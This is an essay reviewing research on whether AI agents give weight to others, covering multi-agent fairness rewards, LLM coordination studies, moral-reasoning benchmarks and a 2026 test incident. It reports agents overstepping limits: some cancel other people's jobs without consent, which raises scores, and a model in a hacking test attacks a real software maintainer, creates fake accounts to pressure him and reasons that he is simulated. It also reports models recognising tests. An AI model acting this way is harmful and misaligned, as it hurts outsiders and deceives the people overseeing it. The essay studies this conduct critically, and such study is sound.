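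In *Kant-Q*'s own method, the agents learn a single action for all of them to take, and each one catches 120 tons. They don't need to give any weight to each other's catches, because when all the boats must act alike, even a boat that counts only its own catch has good reason to spare the lake. The method resembles Hare's demand that a judgement apply to everyone alike, and it works well here because the boats are identical. If one boat needed 15 tons a month to cover its costs, equal catches would ruin it.

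### A penalty for unequal shares

Economists had already written a concern about shares into a utility function. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this formula for player *i* in a group of *n*:

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [*α*ᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [*β*ᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The player's own payoff is *x*ᵢ, and both sums run over the other players. The *α* term is a penalty for being behind. It adds up how far the player is behind each person who has more, and divides by the number of other players so that the penalty doesn't grow just because the group is larger. The *β* term is the corresponding penalty for being ahead.

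Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *β* is no larger than *α*, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has a *β* of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a *β* of 1, she would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible, so they kept *β* below 1, but they set no upper limit on *α*. Someone who is behind and has an *α* of 4 would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

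On the lake, a boat with this utility function scores 5 − 5*β* if it overfishes while the other holds back, so it will hold back too if *β* is above 0.4. If the other boat overfishes, holding back scores −5*α*, which is always worse than the 1 it gets by overfishing. Two such boats can't settle into the arrangement that a moderate *w* allows, where one overfishes and the other holds back, but they can get stuck with both overfishing.

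Fehr and Schmidt call this aversion to inequality "self-centered" because players compare themselves with each of the others but ignore gaps between the others. A player with 10 units receives the same penalty whether two others have 5 each or one has 9 and the other has 1. She would also rather be 2 units ahead than 2 units behind, whereas an impartial rule ranks distributions the same way regardless of who has less.

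### Apples, rivers and fines

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began studying such dilemmas in simple video games. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's penalties to the agents' rewards.

Groups of five agents moved around a grid collecting apples, each worth 1 point. In the game Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply, which gains them no points. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

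Each agent had its own neural network and learned by trial and error, with 24 copies of the agent playing at once. Because agents picked apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues compared the agents' running totals, in which older apples gradually counted for less. Every agent could see the others' totals.

Agents without the penalties did badly in both games. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean regularly, and the group collected many more apples. This worked only if most of the group had the penalty, since selfish agents could exploit the rest. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind helped more. A single agent with it was enough, because that agent fined those who took too much, but the group lost a huge number of points to fines. The same penalty didn't help in Cleanup, where fining an agent doesn't clear any waste.

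When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. They concluded that the penalties had worked partly by giving short-sighted learners an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later. The improvement is therefore evidence about learning as well as about the value of concern.

In two simpler games with no shared resource to protect, the same formula produced both generosity and spite. In one, an agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends its remaining apples to its neighbour. Agents with the penalty for being ahead pressed it, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In the other, an agent with half as many apples as its neighbour can press a button that destroys the neighbour's apples. Agents with the penalty for being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples.

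### Who does the cleaning

In the DeepMind games, agents could read one another's rewards, which real agents can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents to estimate one another's rewards instead. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied the same method to what another agent saw and did. In effect, it estimated how well it would be doing in the other's place.

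Of the several kinds of agent tested on Cleanup, those that gave weight to the average of the others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest agent got none. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples. Agents that had the inequality penalties and estimated the others' rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

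To share well, the agents also had to estimate what the others would get in future. An agent that has just cleaned the river has few apples, but more will soon grow for it. When agents with a strong penalty for being ahead looked only at rewards already received, they stopped eating to avoid getting ahead of the cleaners, and nobody harvested anything. A comparison of how well off agents are therefore has to include their prospects as well as what they have now.

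In Escape Room, another of the games, three of five agents must each give up 1 point to open a door, and each agent waiting at the door then gets 10. Several kinds of agent learned to do this, but the same ones gave up the point in every round, which can't be seen from the group's high total. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier rounds, and the losses were then shared more evenly. But the group earned only about a quarter of the possible total, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

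Judging others by oneself also fails when agents value things differently. In one version of Cleanup, an apple was worth 2 points to two of the agents and 1 point to the others. The agents still divided the apples roughly equally, so those two each got about twice as much reward as the others. Railton's non-egocentric representation of others would have to include what an apple is worth to them.

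Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found worse problems when agents were unequal from the start. In their version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5. With Fehr and Schmidt's penalties, the low-reward agents fell behind and stopped moving. Under a related method that rewards equality, the low-reward agents used their beams to temporarily remove the better-off agents from the game.

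Demir and colleagues' main remedy for envy is to measure each agent's reward against the best and worst it has had so far. In their example, one of two prisoners serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever either of them does. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other serves six, but each scores 0.67 on their own scale. This is a sensible way to tell who is cooperating, and agents trained with it, along with other changes, did cooperate more. But it is a poor measure of how well off they are, because it ignores the inequality that caused the envy and counts the prisoner serving six years as doing just as well as the one serving one.

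*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines a weight on others' rewards with a preference for even shares. It uses the formula (Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *r*ⱼ is agent *j*'s reward and *w*ⱼ is the weight it receives. This is a weighted sum when *ρ* is 1, and lower values of *ρ* favour more even distributions. With equal weights and a *ρ* of 1/2, the formula ranks distributions in the same order as the sum of the rewards' square roots, so it doesn't matter which reward is the agent's own. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents using this formula collected more apples and shared them more evenly than both selfish agents and agents with Fehr and Schmidt's penalties.

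This gives some support to Railton, who recommended in his last Oxford lecture that artificial agents have many social motives at once. These include helping strangers, returning favours, caring about reputation and punishing unfairness even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. He compared this to the redundancy engineers build in for safety. Unlike a spare part, however, an extra motive can do damage, as the points lost to fines in Harvest show.

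### One agent for everyone, or one each

Language models have also played the fishing game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that when GovSim appeared in 2024, few of the models tested sustained the resource. It attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. If so, those failures are weak evidence that the models lacked concern for others. But better reasoning may not be enough, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which it did not reliably produce cooperation.

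In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied more ordinary tasks, in which several people's requests compete for a shared resource. In the 77 scenarios, the resource was a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a software project before a deadline. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team in which each person had their own agent.

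In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their budget allowed. The table gives the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| Model | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

In large teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these unapproved changes usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, because the score measured only the total value of the work, regardless of whose jobs an agent had cancelled.

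At the clinic, urgent patients called when the calendar was already full. To succeed, an agent had to move a routine patient's appointment to another time. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93% of the time as a coordinator, but only 57% of the time when each patient had a separate agent. For Opus 5, the figures were 85% and 70%. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed an urgent patient, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was usually not the reason. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment.

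The coordinator and the team used the same models, so the gap doesn't show that one model gave more weight to others' outcomes than another. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of serving everyone either, because the coordinator also received every request directly. Fairly simple changes often closed the gap. In the computing scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Claude teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, instructions that included not putting off urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95% across all the scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%.

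Hooker's argument that parents may put their own children first depended on some arrangement for orphans. Similarly, a clinic that gives each patient a separate agent needs an arrangement for urgent patients whose agents won't move other patients' appointments.

### Whether the added term is concern

A fishing company might have its boats give weight to one another's catches only because the fleet then makes more money. The company's concern would be instrumental, but that doesn't mean the boats' concern would be too. Parents may love their children because such love helped their ancestors reproduce, but they still care about the children for the children's own sake.

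A more revealing test is whether anything other than the others' good would satisfy the agent equally well. The penalty for being behind fails this test, since an agent can reduce it by destroying its neighbour's apples. A weight on others' payoffs does better if the score depends on what actually happens to them, because the score then rises only when they gain. If the score depends on the agent's readings of their payoffs, the agent could do just as well by tampering with the readings, like the person who closes the window on a crying child. Mohamed and colleagues' agents could not do this, because the training program supplied a record of what every agent did. Researchers could test for this behaviour by giving agents a button that hides the others from view and seeing whether they learn to press it.

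Even a suitable reward may not produce an agent that represents others' interests. In the apple games, the added reward term shaped the agents' learning, but a trained agent chooses its actions based on what it sees. It may clean the river out of habit, without representing the other agents' need for apples. Railton's description fits an agent that predicts how each action would affect the others and counts their utility when it compares the actions. If researchers changed the game so that clean water no longer produced apples for anyone else, this agent would stop cleaning for the others' sake as soon as it understood the change, while an agent with only the habit would continue until further training changed it.

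### Those the reward leaves out

Each of these formulas adds up payoffs over a list of agents. Fehr and Schmidt could use the players in an experiment as the list, but outside the laboratory someone has to decide who is on it. Suppose five automated boats give full weight to one another's catches and none to a villager's catch from his rowing boat. Every ton he lands is a ton they can't catch, so they have a reason to drive him away. Selfish boats would also benefit if he left, but each might leave the job to the others, so the five boats' concern for one another would make them better at getting rid of him.

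Agents can also stop giving weight to the outcomes of members of their own group. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five language-model agents write laws for the GovSim fishery and vote on them. In the harshest version, fishing could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing some members, but they almost never passed them. This looks like concern for the members at risk, though refusing to remove anyone could also mean that everyone starved. The agents' willingness to sacrifice one another was also steerable, so it may reflect their instructions more than any settled concern.

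Giving weight to everyone is not enough if the agent is mistaken about what is good for them. Railton imagined a benign superintelligence that appeared in 1970 and devoted all its resources to the well-being of the humans and animals then alive. Experts then classed same-sex orientation as a mental disorder, and very few people favoured legal recognition for same-sex couples. A system that relied on those experts would have counted gay people's welfare and still built a world that served them badly. In Railton's account, opinion changed because gay people tried out ways of living that nobody had approved, and grew more willing to do so in public. A machine that had committed all its resources to the 1970 view of well-being would have left them little room to do that.

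## Tests of language models: recognising harm and acting on it

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it by people describing harm, regretting it and arguing about who should bear it. Developers train the models further, partly to be helpful and avoid doing damage. The most capable ones now work for hours on difficult tasks with little supervision. If any existing machine has picked up the concern for others that Railton describes, it is probably one of these models.

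A model could recognise a harm without giving it fair weight. It could also weigh the harm well in an essay but ignore it while carrying out a task. Recognition is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can ask the model whether an action would cause harm.

### Finding what matters in a messy case

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six language models and a group of people without philosophical training which features of twelve short moral stories mattered, how much, why, what conclusion followed overall, and what else one would need to know. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did best at picking out the relevant features, with about a 58% chance of beating the human answer. No model did significantly worse than people on any question, even though the researchers had chosen the best of four to six human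 answers for each story.

Kilov and colleagues distrusted this result. The stories came from published datasets, so the models might have seen them in training. The writers had also left out nearly everything irrelevant, so the models didn't have to work out which details mattered. Someone who finds an injured stranger in the street has to notice the injury and disregard details such as the day of the week.

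The second experiment used twelve new stories that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. This time, several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than today's best, so the reversal is better evidence about how to design a test than about what current models can do.

### Essays and checklists

*MoReBench* (2025) describes a much larger test. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A separate language model checks which criteria a response meets.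 The tested models fell well short, and their scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did on this test.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The philosophers had listed everything relevant to a case, whereas the models had written an open-ended analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas too, and measured how much of the philosophers' checklist each one covered.

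| Model | Open answer | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

*MoReBench* reports a result that supports their complaint. Experts wrote answers of about 500 words that were meant to be high quality, and these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. A score well below the maximum is therefore not a sign of poor moral reasoning.

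Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human checklists did not meet *MoReBench*'s own requirement of generality. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the checklists. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, gave much worse open answers than the others, yet its checklist covered nearly as much as Gemini's. Listing every worry a case might raise seems much easier than working out which worries matter most. Zhu and Lazar accept that a checklist mainly shows what a model knows, and that organising the considerations into a sound answer is a different ability.

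They also counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' checklists or only in the humans', in the 100 cases where the human experts seemed to have most to add. Across eleven models, the models' checklists contained more than twice as many of these as the human ones. But for considerations about consequences, harm or benefit, the counts were about even, with 878 only in the models' checklists and 917 only in the humans'. The average model still missed less than one such human consideration per case.

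Lazar co-wrote both the pessimistic paper by Kilov and colleagues and this optimistic one, and the two are compatible. *MoReBench*'s dilemmas average 195 words and present the conflict to the reader. A model can list the considerations in such a case well and still overlook a crucial fact in a long file. Zhu and Lazar themselves cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30% even in fairly clear cases. Models are good at naming harms when someone sets out a moral problem and asks about it, but it is less certain how often they notice harms nobody has pointed out.

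### Moral performance and moral competence

A model can mention all the relevant harms without basing its verdict on them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters for predicting a model's behaviour, because a model that approves the right organ transplants for the wrong reasons may approve the wrong ones when the cases change.

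Their main worry is imitation, which they call the facsimile problem. A model that gives a thoughtful answer about a promise to a dying friend may be reasoning about the promise, or it may be reproducing what people write about such promises. Changing the question can help tell the two apart, as it does with students who have memorised model answers. For example, if the five people on the track in a trolley case are already dead and a model still diverts the trolley onto a living worker, it has recognised the familiar case but overlooked that diverting the trolley saves no one.

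*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, so a test that varies only one may miss a failure. Depending on the prompt, a model can also answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without having a settled one of its own.

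Freire and colleagues add that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. This standard is stricter than Haas and colleagues' definition, which a model could meet without any concern for others. Similarly, someone betting on a hospital ethics committee's decisions would have to take account of every morally relevant consideration, but might care only about winning.

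### New wording, same case

If a model's verdict depends on the morally relevant facts, it should stay the same when only the wording changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models as agents in three scenarios. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will do harm. The researchers wrote five versions of this scenario with the same facts in different words. They also raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. The other two scenarios involved selling an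 upgrade to a confused elderly customer and telling a bank's customer how the bank uses personal data.

Libert and colleagues did not say which choice was right in the original dilemmas. They looked for four things:

- Rewording alone should not change how often the model acts.
- As the stakes rise, the model may change its mind once but should not go back and forth.
- Repeated runs of the same case should mostly give the same answer.
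- When everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model should choose it.

No model did all this across the three scenarios, and success in one did not predict success in another. In the worst case, rewording the description changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points, from almost always to almost never.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion, especially as they chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, where a small change might alter a thoughtful person's answer too. But a paraphrase would not usually take a thoughtful person from almost always choosing an option to almost never choosing it, so many of these verdicts evidently depend on something other than the harm.

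Passing the test would not show concern either. A model that ignored the size of the chemical leak would satisfy the second condition, because its choice would never change. The cost-cutting hospital system could easily be stable and decisive.

### Fine reasons and ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for gaps between the reasons models give and the choices they make. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Another language model then assigned each answer to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These run from avoiding punishment, through respect for law and social order at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

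About 86% of the answers belonged to the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications alongside choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch moral decoupling and suspect that training teaches models to use the language of mature moral thought without thinking that way.

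The evidence for a gap is weaker than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice rather than the choice itself. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights, so the refusal does not belong to any one stage. The uniformity of the answers is more informative, since each model wrote at almost the same level about every dilemma, while people tend to reason differently about a broken promise than about a runaway trolley. This is consistent with a learned style, but also with a careful writer who has settled principles.

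### How many lives for how many

The best-known test of impartiality is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They gave models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or a different number from another, and worked out which set of utilities best predicted the choices. They also measured how often a model's preferences were circular, meaning that it preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Libert and colleagues single out this measure as a sign of incoherence. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, which suggested to Mazeika and colleagues that the models' preferences were not merely random.

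The preferences were not impartial. GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in the United States was worth less than one in China, which was worth less than one in Pakistan. The same model might deny valuing any country's people above another's if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues compared lives by fitting a curve of the form *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of people saved, *b* reflects how much the model favours the group, and *a* reflects how much its choices depend on the number saved. If two groups have the same *a* and their *b*s differ by *d*, then saving one person from the favoured group is worth as much as saving *e*^(*d*/*a*) people from the other. When *d* is 0.2, the ratio is about 1.2 if *a* is 1, but about 7.4 if *a* is 0.1, although the model favours the group no more than before. A high ratio can therefore mean that a model strongly favours some nationalities,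 or that its choices depend little on how many people are saved. Either would be a fault in an agent that was supposed to weigh everyone's life equally.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, criticised Mazeika and colleagues' method of making the models pick one of two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues allowed "no preference" as an answer, GPT-4o usually gave it. A forced choice can make a tiny leaning look like a firm ranking of nations. But a dispatcher with one ambulance and two callers has to choose, and if a model running the service regularly broke ties by nationality, some people would die because of it.

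Another possible explanation is that the model treated nationality as a clue to the patients' circumstances. Average incomes are lower in Pakistan than in China and lower in China than in the United States. A prioritarian who knew nothing else about the patients might therefore rank the three in the order GPT-4o did. To rule this out, researchers would have to specify that the patients were the same age and equally healthy and well off.

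### Dividing things up

A model can value everyone's life equally and still divide goods badly. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna asked models to divide goods among people who valued them differently, sometimes with money that could make up for an uneven division. The models often chose different divisions from those people prefer, and they failed to use the money to reduce inequality. Some did far better when they could choose from a menu of ready-made divisions.

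The menu had much the same effect as Zhu and Lazar's checklists. A model may be able to recognise a fair division without producing one unprompted. If an agent runs a clinic's calendar, patients benefit only if it can produce a fair division unprompted, because nobody will give it a menu that includes one. *MoReBench* reports that models reason more readily within some moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, than within others. Both theories are impartial, but the ability to reason within them evidently does not ensure that a model will divide things as either would recommend.

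### An attack on a real person

All these tests involve invented people. In July 2026, an AI agent targeted a real one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on and had disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment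 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident is weak evidence about its concern for others, since nobody has obligations to a fictional person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for the institute by replaying the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

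During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements implying or making explicit that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or interrupted it to ask about the maintainer.

With about four pieces of information added, the model answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 added.

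Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model not to attack, which cut the attack rate from 100% to 12% (three of 25 runs). They found it worrying that even this did not always work. Sixteen statements about who would be hurt had no effect on the rate, so in this situation the prohibition affected the model's behaviour far more than the facts that made attacking wrong.

### Knowing and not caring?

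This looks like the gap between knowing and caring that researchers have reported in some psychopaths, but the model may not have been thinking about the harm while it worked. Among the models that attacked in these replays, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%. A direct question makes a model consider the maintainer, but a long technical task may not. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

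When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, with finishing the task as the likely motive.

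The model's excuses do not show that it gave weight to harm. An agent that gave the maintainer's interests no weight would seem to have no reason to pretend that he was imaginary. But the model would also have had a reason to pretend if training had taught it to stay within the rules of its task, since those rules would allow an attack on a simulated target.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own replays and found that a warning worked much better before the attack than during it. When researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to say that its actions could hurt real people, the chance that it would begin the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit proof that the developers were real raised that to only 5%. Anthropic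 calls this momentum, because the model's notes about its progress had led it to treat its approach as already approved.

Anthropic's early warning had a large effect, and the institute's additions had none. Timing may explain the difference, because the institute made its changes when the model had already settled on the attack and was about to submit the code. Anthropic's warning also spelled out the danger to people, while many of the institute's additions only gave facts from which the model could infer it. Either way, Mythos 5 responded to such information while it was choosing a plan and largely stopped responding once it had one.

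Anthropic called the fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal tests. It also concluded that the model had no aims of its own beyond the assigned task. The cost-cutting hospital illustrates the same kind of failure, in which an agent can hurt people who are in the way of its goal without wishing them ill.

### Why newer models attacked less

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models Anthropic tried at the same point in the incident behaved better, starting the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios in which a hacking exercise gave them an opportunity to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

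| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

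GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too hard, so it might score worse if attacking were easier. OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked more often. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside its task. This is much more encouraging, although the researchers counted those two separate reasons together.

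Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, though Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. A model that behaves well because it expects an examiner to read the transcript does so for an instrumental reason.

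GPT-6 Astra's figure has the opposite problem, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the limits of its task, but they are poor evidence of how it would treat someone it believed to be real.

### What behaviour can show about concern

Behavioural evidence is clearest when concern is missing. If a model can identify an act as harmful to someone, can refrain from it, and acts the same way whether or not the victim is real, then the harm to that person is not affecting its choice. The institute's replays come close to showing this for Mythos 5 at one point in one kind of task. They do not show that harm never affects its choices, and Anthropic's early warnings suggest that it sometimes does. A highly intelligent model without any concern for others would confirm the orthogonality thesis, but on this evidence Mythos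 5 is not a clear example of one.

Showing that concern is present is harder, because good behaviour can have many other causes. A model may refrain from hurting someone because a rule forbids it, because it suspects a test, or because training rewarded such refusals. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations one at a time, much as Warneken and Tomasello did when they had a man throw down his marker on purpose.

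Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent finds that it can do so by letting a patient's referral expire. No rule forbids this, and as far as the agent can tell, nobody will find out. Researchers could vary how ill the patient is and measure how much of its target the agent gives up to keep the referral active. If it gives up more for sicker patients, the severity of their illness affects its decisions. As with the simulated agents, researchers could also check whether the agent would just as readily delete the patient's symptoms from its records as keep the referral active.

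A sceptic could still say that an agent that passed had only learned to imitate a caring person, even when alone. This objection would be weak on Railton's account, which does not require feeling. If an imitation reliably kept the patient's referral active when doing so set back the agent's own target and nobody was watching, it would be hard to distinguish from what he describes. Someone who thinks that concern requires feeling or responsibility would want evidence that no pattern of choices could supply.

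The experiment works only if the agent believes it is alone with a real patient. Models are becoming better at recognising tests, so researchers will find it increasingly difficult to convince a capable model that its choice is unobserved.
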